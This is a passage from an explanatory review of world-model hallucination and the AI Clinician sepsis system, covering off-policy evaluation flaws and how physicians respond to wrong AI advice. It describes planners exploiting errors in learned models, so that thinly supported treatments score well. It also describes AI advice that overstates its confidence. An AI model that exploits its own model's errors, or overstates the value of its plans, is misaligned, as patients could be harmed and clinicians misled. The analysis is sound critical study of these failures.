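*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* argues that such errors come mainly from gaps in data coverage. It defines a hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. The researchers trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and found that hallucinations were concentrated in situations the training recordings rarely covered.

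They also tested three warning signs that need no labels. One is how much a predicted code changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes it again. Another is how unsettled the prediction remains in the final stages of its generation. The last is how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise. Each had a correlation of about 0.80 in size with the error in some 9,000 recorded clips that the model had not seen in training. (A later section covers the use of such signs while a robot is running.)

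The missed grasps fit this account well, because the models' training data probably included few failures, and training on failures reduced the error. The DreamDojo results also fit, since extra demonstrations add data without covering the actions that go wrong. Jia and colleagues' world models failed on the same kinds of Meta-World tasks they had trained on, so training data can cover a task without covering every action a planner might try.

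Other results show that data coverage explains only some of the failures. When Jia and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of DINO-WM's predictor to six bits, the share of PushT failures that were scoring failures rose from 22% to 80%, although the training data had not changed. No amount of data would have helped the planner that failed with distant targets, because it already used the exact simulator.

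The correlation of 0.80 also comes from recorded behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the signs would catch errors in plans that a planner has chosen.

The paper's own attempt at prevention shows that the kind of data matters. The researchers took ten new tasks and collected 50 runs of each in several ways, then retrained the model and measured how well a planner performed with it. Scores run from 0 to 1:

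| New data for each task | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| 50 runs with random actions | 0.228 |
| 50 runs chosen for high predicted error | 0.325 |
| 50 runs by a person or an expert policy | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 0.390 |

Retraining on data from random actions greatly improved the predicted images, which went from much less accurate than repeating the last frame to more accurate. But the planning score fell. With only three test episodes per task, the fall may be chance, but there was certainly no gain to match the better images. To improve a planner, new data has to cover the situations its plans pass through, and a lower average prediction error doesn't show that the data covers them.

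### What counted as reality

Most of these experiments used a physics simulator to represent the real world:

| Work | What the predictions were compared with |
|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Four simulated environments; two of the world models had learned from real-robot recordings |
| Alrasheed and colleagues | A simulator for all control tests; recordings of a real robot for a separate ranking test |
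| Sommer and Schilling | Simulators |
| *Dream-MPC* | Simulators |
| *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* | Simulators |
| Yang and colleagues | Failures that the researchers designed but did not execute |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two simulators, and a real humanoid robot on two tasks; the scene-change tests were all simulated |
| *World Action Planner* | Simulators and a real robot |

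The ranking test of Alrasheed and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much harder real recordings are than simulated ones. They measured how far ahead a target could be before a world model with a five-step rollout stopped reliably ranking good actions above random ones. The limit was five to ten steps in simulation, and between zero and five on 2,958 recorded episodes of a real robot arm. The robots moved at different rates, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but some of the models could not rank actions reliably at any distance on the real recordings.

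## The AI Clinician's treatment recommendations for sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors in intensive care usually give fluid through a drip, and if blood pressure stays low they add a vasopressor, a drug that raises it by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little treatment leaves the organs without enough blood, while too much fluid can fill the lungs and too much vasopressor can harm the heart. Nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient, and doctors' practice varies widely. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues tried to compute the best doses from hospital records. Their system, the AI Clinician, proposes doses of fluid and vasopressor every four hours, and a doctor decides whether to follow them.

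The AI Clinician is an offline method, but its policy can't be given a final test run as the policies for simulated walkers and hoppers are. It would be unethical to try an unproven policy on patients just to measure its performance, so the evidence for the AI Clinician consists of statistical estimates.

### From hospital records to a policy

The researchers began with 17,083 intensive-care admissions of adults with sepsis at a Boston teaching hospital and used 80% of them for training:

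1. Cut each patient's record into four-hour steps and describe each step by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
2. Sort the steps into 750 groups with similar values. Each group is a state, and two more states represent survival and death.
3. Sort the treatments into 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The lowest level of each is none.
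4. For each state and action, count how often patients moved to each other state, and turn the counts into probabilities. Leave out actions that doctors took fewer than five times in that state.
5. Set the reward at +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not. Compute the action with the highest expected return in every state.

The table of probabilities from step 4 is a simple world model. Step 5 searches as thoroughly as possible by finding the exact best policy for that table, so any error in the table that raises the score will influence the result. The data behind the table are also sparse. The training records contain roughly 200,000 four-hour steps, an average of about ten for each of the 18,750 combinations of state and action. Doctors mostly choose among a few actions in any one state, so many combinations have far fewer.

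Komorowski and colleagues tested the policy on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive-care units. They estimated its value at 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, so a value of 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would die under the policy, whereas 16.4% of these patients actually died in hospital. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors used them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the policy recommended.

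The AI Clinician's policy came from 13,666 admissions. Wighton wrote in the university's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, that the system had learnt from the records of about 100,000 patients, but most of those records were used only to test it.

### Judging a policy by other people's decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy from decisions that people made under another. Komorowski and colleagues used a form of importance sampling, which averages the recorded outcomes but gives each patient a different weight. The weight is the product, over all the patient's four-hour steps, of

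(probability that the new policy gives the dose the patient received) / (probability that doctors give that dose in that state).

Suppose doctors choose the recommended dose half the time. A patient who received it at each of four steps has a weight of 2⁴, or 16, and represents 15 others whose treatment departed from the policy at least once. Those others have a weight of zero. With 13 steps, only one patient in 8,192 would match the policy throughout, and that patient's survival or death would count 8,192 times.

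Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured how few patients remain. They trained a similar sepsis policy on the Boston records and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had a weight above zero. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, so they were also unusual cases. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, including Komorowski, co-wrote this paper, which appeared five months before theirs.

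To avoid weights of zero, the AI Clinician's evaluation treated the policy as giving the recommended dose 99% of the time and splitting the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. Every patient then counts, but a single dose that differs from the recommendation still cuts that patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal.

The method can also give a high score to a policy for the wrong reason. In one comparison by Gottesman and colleagues, never treating anyone seemed to be the best policy. Only patients who received no fluid and no vasopressor match that policy, and doctors leave patients untreated when they are fairly well. Most of these patients survive, and the calculation counts their survival as a result of the policy.

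The lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendations is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses and got a U-shaped curve, with the lowest mortality where the gap was zero. They got similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses are small on the scale of the plot, so the patients with large gaps are mainly the very sick ones.

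One could instead estimate the policy's value with the world model, as a planner does. Gottesman and colleagues' world model gave their policy a value of about 70. They discounted rewards by 5% per step, so the value would be only about 50 even if every patient survived a stay of normal length. A value of 70 would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care in about half the usual time.

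Komorowski and colleagues avoided that estimate because they knew such estimates to be biased. They also built 500 versions of the model and kept the one whose policy had the best cautious estimate, which is another search that favours policies whose estimates are too high by chance. Testing the chosen policy on other hospitals' records removes that part of the inflation, but not a bias towards healthier patients, which can arise in any hospital's records.

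### Reading simulated patients beside real ones

An overall score says little about why a policy does well. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its developers' published code, using 20,090 admissions from the same hospital, and looked at what it predicted for individual patients. Their method, trajectory inspection, has three stages:

1. Choose cases in which the policy's advice or the model's forecast is surprising. For advice, they looked for states in which doctors had taken the recommended action at most 1% of the time and usually treated far less aggressively. For forecasts, they ran five rollouts from the start of each recorded stay and looked for starting states where the simulated outcomes were much better than the real ones.
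2. Have a clinician read the rollouts beside the patient's measurements and medical notes.
3. Turn anything implausible into a question, and check it against the whole dataset.

The first case was a woman recovering from heart bypass surgery. About 12 hours into her stay, a scan showed signs of fluid in her lungs. By 20 hours, her doctors had stopped or greatly reduced both treatments, and she later went home in good condition. At the 20-hour mark, the policy recommended restarting both at larger doses, which would probably have raised the risk of more fluid in her lungs. In two of the five rollouts, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor. In reality, doctors wean a patient off the drug and watch her before she leaves. Her simulated blood pressure also barely changed after the drug, which normally works within half an hour.

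The second was a man who had collapsed and turned out to have advanced lung cancer. He died within 90 days, but he survived in all five rollouts, two of which ended after four hours. The policy mainly recommended restricting fluid and vasopressors, which could not have cured his cancer, and the model's 750 states didn't represent the tumour. He and his doctors eventually chose comfort over further treatment, so by then survival may also have been the wrong goal to reward.

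The cases with the largest gap between forecast and outcome will include some patients who were just unlucky. The notes help because they show whether the simulated course was medically possible. Two patients are too few to show a general fault, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, so the checks on the whole dataset matter more.

### Six patients who survived

The bypass patient's state was a mild one, with nearly normal measurements apart from a slightly raised white blood cell count. It occurred 632 times in the training records. Doctors most often gave only enough fluid to keep the drip open:

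| | Most common treatment | AI Clinician's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid over four hours | 30 cc | 848 cc |
| Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) | None | 0.13 |
| Times doctors gave it | 161 | 6 |
| Survived | 148 | 6 |
| Died | 13 | 0 |
| Observed survival | 92% | 100% |
| Lower end of 95% confidence interval | 87% | 54% |

The six survivors in the last row prove little about the recommended treatment. If it saved only 54% of such patients, all six would still survive one time in 40, the usual cut-off for a 95% interval. If it saved 92%, the same as the common treatment, all six would survive 60% of the time. The six may also have differed from the other patients in ways the state didn't record, since their doctors presumably had some reason for choosing such an unusual treatment.

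The search makes this worse because it picks the best result from many rare actions. Suppose that in one state, doctors have tried each of ten treatments six times, and each treatment has a true survival rate of 80%. Each has a 26% chance of a perfect record, but there is a 95% chance that at least one of the ten has one. A planner that compares observed survival will almost always prefer one of these to a treatment that saves 92%. The AI Clinician's calculation is more complicated, since it also uses the values of later states, but it too ignores the number of patients behind each figure. Ranking treatments by the lower ends of their intervals would have kept the common treatment, and the uncertainty penalties used in offline learning work in a similar way.

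The developers had tried to prevent this by excluding actions that doctors took fewer than five times, but an action taken six times was still allowed. Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 states in which doctors had chosen the recommended action least often. Doctors had taken it an average of 6.4 times per state, compared with 154.5 times for the most common action. In 99 of these states the most common treatment included no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87, and in 49 the dose was large. These states accounted for 26.2% of all the steps in the training data, so the bypass patient's state was not an isolated case.

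### Patients who leave too early

The rollouts that ended after four hours resulted from how the data was prepared. The code kept at most 20 steps, or 80 hours, of each stay. Many records were censored, meaning the patient was still in intensive care at that point. The code ended each censored record with a move straight to the survival or death state, depending on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. In the data, a patient on heavy treatment at hour 80 could therefore appear to leave intensive care immediately and survive.

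The model cannot learn that these departures happen only at step 20, because its predictions depend only on the patient's current state and treatment, not on time. It has to spread the departures over earlier steps. If every patient stayed for exactly 20 steps and all of them were in the same state throughout, one step in 20 would end in departure, so the model would give every patient a 5% chance of leaving at each step. In rollouts, 23% of patients would leave within the first five steps, although no real patient did.

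The average simulated stay in this example is still 20 steps, so comparing averages would not reveal a problem. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) describes such a comparison by the AI Clinician's developers. In 2.5 million simulated stays, 22.47% of patients died and the average stay was 14.51 steps, compared with 22.5% and 14.42 steps in the data. Ji and colleagues instead compared the full distribution of stay lengths. Real stays clustered around a typical length, while in the rollouts the shortest stays were the most common.

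The developers' check also simulated the doctors' decisions rather than the policy the search had found. As with the ant-like robot's world model in the first section, accuracy on ordinary plans is weak evidence of accuracy on plans that a planner has selected. In the training records, 4.9% of the stays that ended in discharge and survival ended with the patient still on a vasopressor, and 2.6% ended with the patient on a large dose. In rollouts under the AI Clinician's policy, the figures were 52.8% and 31.2%.

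Part of that rise occurs because the policy prescribes the drug more often. Ji and colleagues suggest two reasons why the model treats such discharges as normal. One is censoring, since 10.3% of the censored survivors were on a vasopressor when their records stopped. The other is that each four-hour step records only the highest dose, so a patient who received the drug briefly and was stable three hours later looks the same as one who was discharged while still dependent on it.

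This was model exploitation because the table overstated the chance of survival for certain combinations of states and treatments, and the search chose policies that led to them.

### Too little treatment or too much

Other critics had worried about the opposite error, too little treatment. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the 500 models a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They also trained their own version on 5,366 patients, and it recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours.

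They blamed the evaluation and the data. When a very sick patient dies, the death counts against the doctors but has almost no weight in the score of a policy that would have treated the patient differently. A policy can therefore avoid a bad score by differing from the doctors in the hardest cases. The data's four-hour steps also hide cause and effect. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same step, the average for that step may look normal. The record then shows a patient with normal blood pressure receiving the drug.

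In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the score of the no-drug policy came from healthier patients. They argued that this bias could not be the main reason for the AI Clinician's score, because it prescribes more vasopressor than doctors do. But this shows only that its policy differs from giving no drugs. Its score could still come from a small, unrepresentative group of patients, as the 25 matching patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test suggest.

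The reply made stronger points about the replication. Jeter and colleagues had included only patients who received both treatments, had used one-hour steps and had shown only one patient, whose own doctors had also tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours. The reply also defended rewarding survival alone, since trials have found that improving short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival. It accepted that four-hour steps were coarse.

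The developers also wrote that the AI Clinician doesn't suggest decisions that doctors almost never made. They based this on 513 of the 750 states, where doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, doctors had taken it 5% of the time or less. Ji and colleagues later found that the rarest recommendations affected a large share of patients' time in intensive care.

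The two complaints, too little treatment and too much, can have the same cause, which is that the search favors the action with the least evidence. Gottesman and colleagues found that their policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment and many die, so the data show poor outcomes for aggressive treatment and contain hardly any examples of minimal treatment. For mildly ill patients, minimal treatment is common and large doses are rare, so the search favors a large dose.

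Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, built a system that shows doctors a range of acceptable doses and marks those that never occur in the data. It estimates uncertainty by recomputing the values on resampled records. By this measure, 69.9% of the doctors' actions were worse than the recommendation with 99% confidence. But resampling measures only the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients. If doctors treated some patients more aggressively because of a symptom missing from the data, resampling can't reveal the resulting bias, because every resampled dataset lacks that symptom too. Liu and colleagues did find a bias against aggressive treatment, which arose when patients who needed different care were grouped into the same state. They reduced it by taking patients' treatments and outcomes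 into account when grouping them.

The recommended treatments also depend heavily on how the data are grouped. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same data into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point of the sorting program. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. When they used 200 states, agreement with the first policy was 14%.

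The records may also contain too little information about the effects of different doses. In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) trained neural networks on data from 33,779 patients to predict how the severity of sepsis would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. Networks that received the actual doses predicted hardly better than networks that didn't, and shuffling the doses between patients made little difference. If a model cannot learn a dose's effect from the data, its ranking of doses will consist largely of error. The results are preliminary, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that a better model might make more use of the doses.

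### Testing for obvious hazards

Four years after the original paper, some of its authors checked the system for decisions that almost any doctor would call dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazards with the help of clinical experts:

- leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated;
- giving the maximum dose of vasopressor when blood pressure is already high;
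- giving no fluid when blood pressure and the pressure in the large veins are both low;
- giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient who already has too much.

Doctors had made hazardous decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records, or about 2.2%. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079, about 7% fewer. Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points from the reward for each hazardous decision and retrained the system, which reduced the number to 18,929, or 12% fewer than the doctors. Doctors may have made some of these decisions deliberately, for example when a patient with a brain haemorrhage needed high blood pressure.

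These rules catch only extreme doses. The recommendation in the bypass patient's state was 212 cc of fluid an hour with 0.13 micrograms of vasopressor, which is below the study's overdose limits of 240 and 0.65. A policy could satisfy these rules and still make every error that Ji and colleagues found.

Festor and colleagues also report an estimated value of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the safer one and 0 for the doctors. If the rewards were still +100 and −100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost no patients die, and a value of 0 would mean that half of the doctors' patients die, but 18.9% of patients in the original Boston data died within 90 days. The estimates therefore give little idea of how many lives either policy would save, and Festor and colleagues note that estimating outcomes under an untried policy remains difficult.

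### From the records to the bedside

In October 2018, the research centre that supported the work announced that the next step was a trial in British hospitals (Imperial BRC, 2018). In their 2019 reply, the developers described the system as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Progress since then has been slow.

According to *AI Clinician XP1*, a summary from the UK's Health Research Authority, the first hospital study was to run the system in "shadow mode" in two National Health Service trusts, with its recommendations hidden from the doctors on duty. Researchers could then compare the recommendations with the doctors' actual decisions without affecting anyone's care. A later stage would show the recommendations to clinicians. DecenTrialz's 2026 copy of the registry entry, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision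 Support System*, lists the study's status as unknown.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a planned follow-up study in which the system would run in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units. The study would enrol an estimated 64 participants and test whether the system is practical to use, in preparation for a large randomised trial of its effect on patients. The listing, which may be out of date, still gave the study's status as "Not yet enrolling" in early 2026. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review, says that such systems need careful validation and prospective evaluation before hospitals deploy them.

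A randomised trial would measure outcomes for patients whose doctors see the recommendations, and those outcomes also depend on how often the doctors follow them. Researchers have already studied how doctors respond to such recommendations in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which used a version of the AI Clinician, and in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026).

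## How physicians respond to wrong treatment advice

A wrong dose recommended by a system like the AI Clinician does no harm if the doctor refuses to give it. Researchers have tested how reliably doctors refuse such doses, using mannequins and written cases because giving deliberately bad advice about real patients would be dangerous.

### Extreme doses in a mock ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a bedside monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. A screen then showed an AI system's recommended doses, and the physician could revise the prescription or ask for a senior colleague's opinion. Finally, the physician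 said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation automatically.

The researchers invented all the recommendations without using a real AI system. In 76 of the 228 trials, they made the advice unsafe by setting one or both doses extremely high or low. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient with leaky heart valves and elevated blood pressure.

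The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. In 92% of the unsafe trials, they either stopped the recommendation or asked for a senior opinion. The study's abstract gives 92% as the share of clinicians who rejected unsafe advice, but that figure includes trials in which the physician only asked for help. The physicians did not stop about 13 unsafe recommendations, and for about six of those they did not ask for help either.

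Given the 29%, the 83% may overstate how often physicians recognised the danger. Some may have been reluctant to let a machine dose a patient at all, and would have stopped some unsafe recommendations for that reason alone.

In half of the unsafe trials, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, switched from stopping an unsafe recommendation to accepting it. Junior physicians were more likely to want a second opinion (70% against 28% for senior physicians), so the safety of their decisions depends partly on having someone to ask.

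Several conditions made the errors easier to catch than they would be on a busy ward. The physicians were under no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. A third of the advice was unsafe, and the unsafe doses were extreme. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unsafe advice may have inflated the share of it that physicians stopped.

### Where the physicians looked

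The screen also showed four explanations: how much better the recommended doses scored than the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five patient measurements that had counted most, and the three most influential past cases. Developers hope such explanations will help doctors work out why a recommendation is wrong.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 19 physicians whose eye movements the equipment could record. They fixed their gaze on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations each with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to show whether that difference was real. The physicians did not look back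 at the chart or the monitor significantly more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

The physicians still rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings of each type of explanation did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. A developer who relied on a questionnaire could therefore conclude that explanations protect patients even if doctors hardly use them.

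Reading an explanation more closely might not help a physician catch an exploited error. If a model overrates a dose, an explanation based on that model's scores or predicted mortality will repeat the mistake. For the bypass patient in the previous section, such an explanation would have shown excellent predicted survival without revealing that the prediction rested on six earlier cases. Showing how many similar patients had received the dose would have been more useful. This is an inference, because the explanations in the mock ward accompanied invented advice.

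### How far a recommendation moves a dose

A physician can refuse a recommendation and still be influenced by it. In the mock ward, physicians changed at least one dose in 46% of trials after seeing the advice. Vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses changed less after unsafe advice (40 ml an hour) than after safe advice (80 ml an hour).

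Festor and colleagues also measured influence as a fraction, from 0 if the physician kept the original dose to 1 if they adopted the recommended one. This fraction did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. If physicians discount all advice by about the same proportion, an extreme recommendation will change their dose more. For example, if a physician plans a dose of 0.1 and moves a fifth of the way towards the advice, a recommendation of 0.2 raises the dose to 0.12, but a recommendation of 0.6 doubles it to 0.2.

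Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, compared sources of advice. They showed 86 intensive-care doctors written sepsis cases with no advice, with other doctors' doses, with an AI suggestion, or with an AI suggestion and a list of the measurements behind it. These are the average differences from the doses that doctors chose without advice:

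| Information shown | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Only the shifts after AI suggestions were statistically significant, and adding an explanation did not make them larger. Neither clinical experience nor enthusiasm for AI clearly predicted how closely a doctor followed the advice. Doses varied more between doctors when the suggestion was higher than the usual dose and less when it was lower. The study did not rate any advice as right or wrong, so it cannot show whether the AI suggestions improved the doses they changed.

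Investors also moved part of the way towards an AI's advice in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios. They moved 41% of the way on average, and a stated rationale made no significant difference.

### Improving on poor advice

Accepting part of a recommendation can help when the advice is nearly right. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 clinicians thought aloud while treating real patient cases with a version of the AI Clinician. Some ignored it throughout, and some followed at least part of every recommendation. Others accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, or "negotiated" by following one part and changing or delaying another. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the system but did not appear to make them agree with it more often.

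Sivaraman and colleagues then tested whether such negotiation leads to good decisions. They recruited 228 American critical-care physicians and wrote six complex cases based on real patients. Five sepsis experts had rated the 14 to 16 possible treatments for each case without seeing any AI output, and the researchers counted the top-rated treatments as optimal. Each physician treated four to six cases, one of them without advice, and saw advice in one of three formats:

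| Advice shown | Optimal choices by physicians | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | – |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself, and significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. But their lead of nine percentage points over unaided decisions was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077). The study shows that physicians can overcome poor advice, but it does not establish whether they would have done as well without it.

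Many of the physicians seem to have done what Sivaraman and colleagues call "advice adaptation". The researchers placed the treatments on a grid, with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other, and looked for choices one square away from the recommendation. When the advice was poor, the share of physicians choosing such a neighbouring plan rose from 25.5% without the advice to 38.8% with it. When the advice was good, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. The rise was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes was. Physicians often kept the recommended fluid plan and changed the vasopressor.

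Some physicians followed bad advice. The share who chose exactly the recommended plan rose from 8.0% without advice to 26.8% with it, and the rise was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

Adaptation also worked because the best treatment was often close to the recommended one. With poor advice, the odds of an optimal choice were 48 times higher for plans close to the recommended one than for plans further away, although the estimate is imprecise (95% interval 14 to 173). If a recommendation is wrong about both fluid and vasopressor, a physician who makes a small correction could still end up with a bad plan. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, so it is better evidence of how the physicians decided than of how well adaptation would work elsewhere.

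The softer formats did worse than a single recommendation, although they had seemed likely to protect physicians' independence. Physicians who saw several options tended to pick one of them whether the options were good or poor, and a few were confused when the options conflicted. Those who saw options to avoid sometimes gave up a good treatment because the system had listed it. A single recommendation may leave physicians more attention for the patient. Of the seven participants who wrote that the advice made them think harder about the case, five had seen the single recommendation.

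### Good average results and poor advice in complex cases

Before the experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues had tested the same system on the records of 6,928 patients. The estimated value of its recommendations was 2.97 points higher than that of the original doctors' decisions, on a scale where survival scored 15 and death scored −15. But it was 2.98 points lower than the doctors' for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, and 1.43 points lower for patients whose plausible treatments differed widely. Neither shortfall was clearly different from zero, but in both groups the system did significantly worse relative to the doctors than it did for other patients.

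These estimates use a form of importance sampling, so they share the weaknesses described in the previous section. They still suggest that advice can score well overall but be poor in the cases where physicians most want help. The experiment used only complex cases, so it does not show how physicians would respond to advice about routine ones.

The system finds 100 similar moments in past patients' records, compares the death rates after each treatment and recommends the treatment with the lowest rate. It also doesn't plan by simulating the course of an illness, though it can still suffer from the optimizer's curse, because some of those rates may be based on few patients.

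### Why exploited errors may be harder to catch

None of these experiments gave physicians advice that a planner had chosen by exploiting a faulty model. Physicians would probably catch a smaller share of such errors than the 83% caught in the mock ward, but this is an inference.

Extreme doses are easy to notice, and *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) notes in a summary of earlier research that people follow extreme advice less. But a planner can exploit an error without recommending an extreme dose. The doses recommended for the bypass patient, for example, were below the overdose limits. Planners also tend to err where data are scarce, and doctors are often unsure in those cases too. In a visual reasoning task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were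 least confident in their own and 36% of the time when they were most confident.

Physicians detected errors less often in experiments where the errors were less obvious. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system.

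In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people judged whether images contained more dark or light cells. The AI was wrong only about images that were 60% dark, which were among the harder ones to judge. Unaided people misjudged 4% of these images, but people with the AI's advice misjudged 35%, or 32% if they had been warned that it could make mistakes.

Wrong advice from AI still misleads physicians who have been trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Deliberate errors in ChatGPT's advice on three of six cases lowered their average diagnostic score by 14 percentage points. If scores on the other three cases were unaffected, the average loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

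Physicians may keep believing wrong treatment advice even after seeing how their patients fare. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or weakly sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each outcome, but still rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct rating was 50 for both. The label had led them to treat 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients, so each physician saw only about three of those 30 go without the drug and had little evidence with which to test the label.

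These tasks involve diagnoses, labels and images, and the physicians in the study by Vinas and colleagues had no medical details that could have raised doubts. The inference could also be wrong for some plans that exploit simulator errors. The AI Clinician often recommended treatments that doctors almost never give, and an experienced doctor might reject them as unusual. A direct test would show physicians a planner's recommendations, including some that later analysis had traced to model errors.

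### When the system states its confidence

The mock ward study presented its invented advice with the same apparent confidence whether it was safe or unsafe, and the 2023 dosing study gave no uncertainty range with its suggestions. Experiments outside medicine show how stated confidence can affect people's responses to advice.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. Each person answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People adopted its wrong answers 28% of the time when its confidence matched its accuracy and 41% of the time when its confidence was ten points too high. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI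 noticed that it was overconfident.

In a second experiment, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident and gave feedback on every practice answer. Now 74% noticed the overconfidence, and they adopted fewer wrong answers. But they also trusted the AI less and rejected more of its correct answers, so their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

A planner that outputs the predicted return of its chosen plan resembles the overconfident AI. But it overstates the return by an amount that varies from plan to plan, so a general warning to subtract ten points would not correct the error.

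An AI's stated confidence also affects how confident people are in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI displayed high certainty, but the type of explanation made no difference. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident after the AI was removed. In five experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to mostly wrong advice almost stopped admitting ignorance. When accuracy was not rewarded, they gave fewer correct answers than people without the advice and were more confident in them. A doctor's confidence after reading a recommendation is therefore poor evidence that the recommendation is sound.

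A system can also withhold advice when it has little basis for it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond when an AI sometimes withholds advice on a series of personal finance decisions. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgement. People who considered themselves inexpert tended to accept less. The AI abstained at random and all its advice was sound, so the experiment does not show whether withholding poorly supported advice helps people reject the wrong recommendations a system still makes.

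## Language-model agents that predict the results of their own plans

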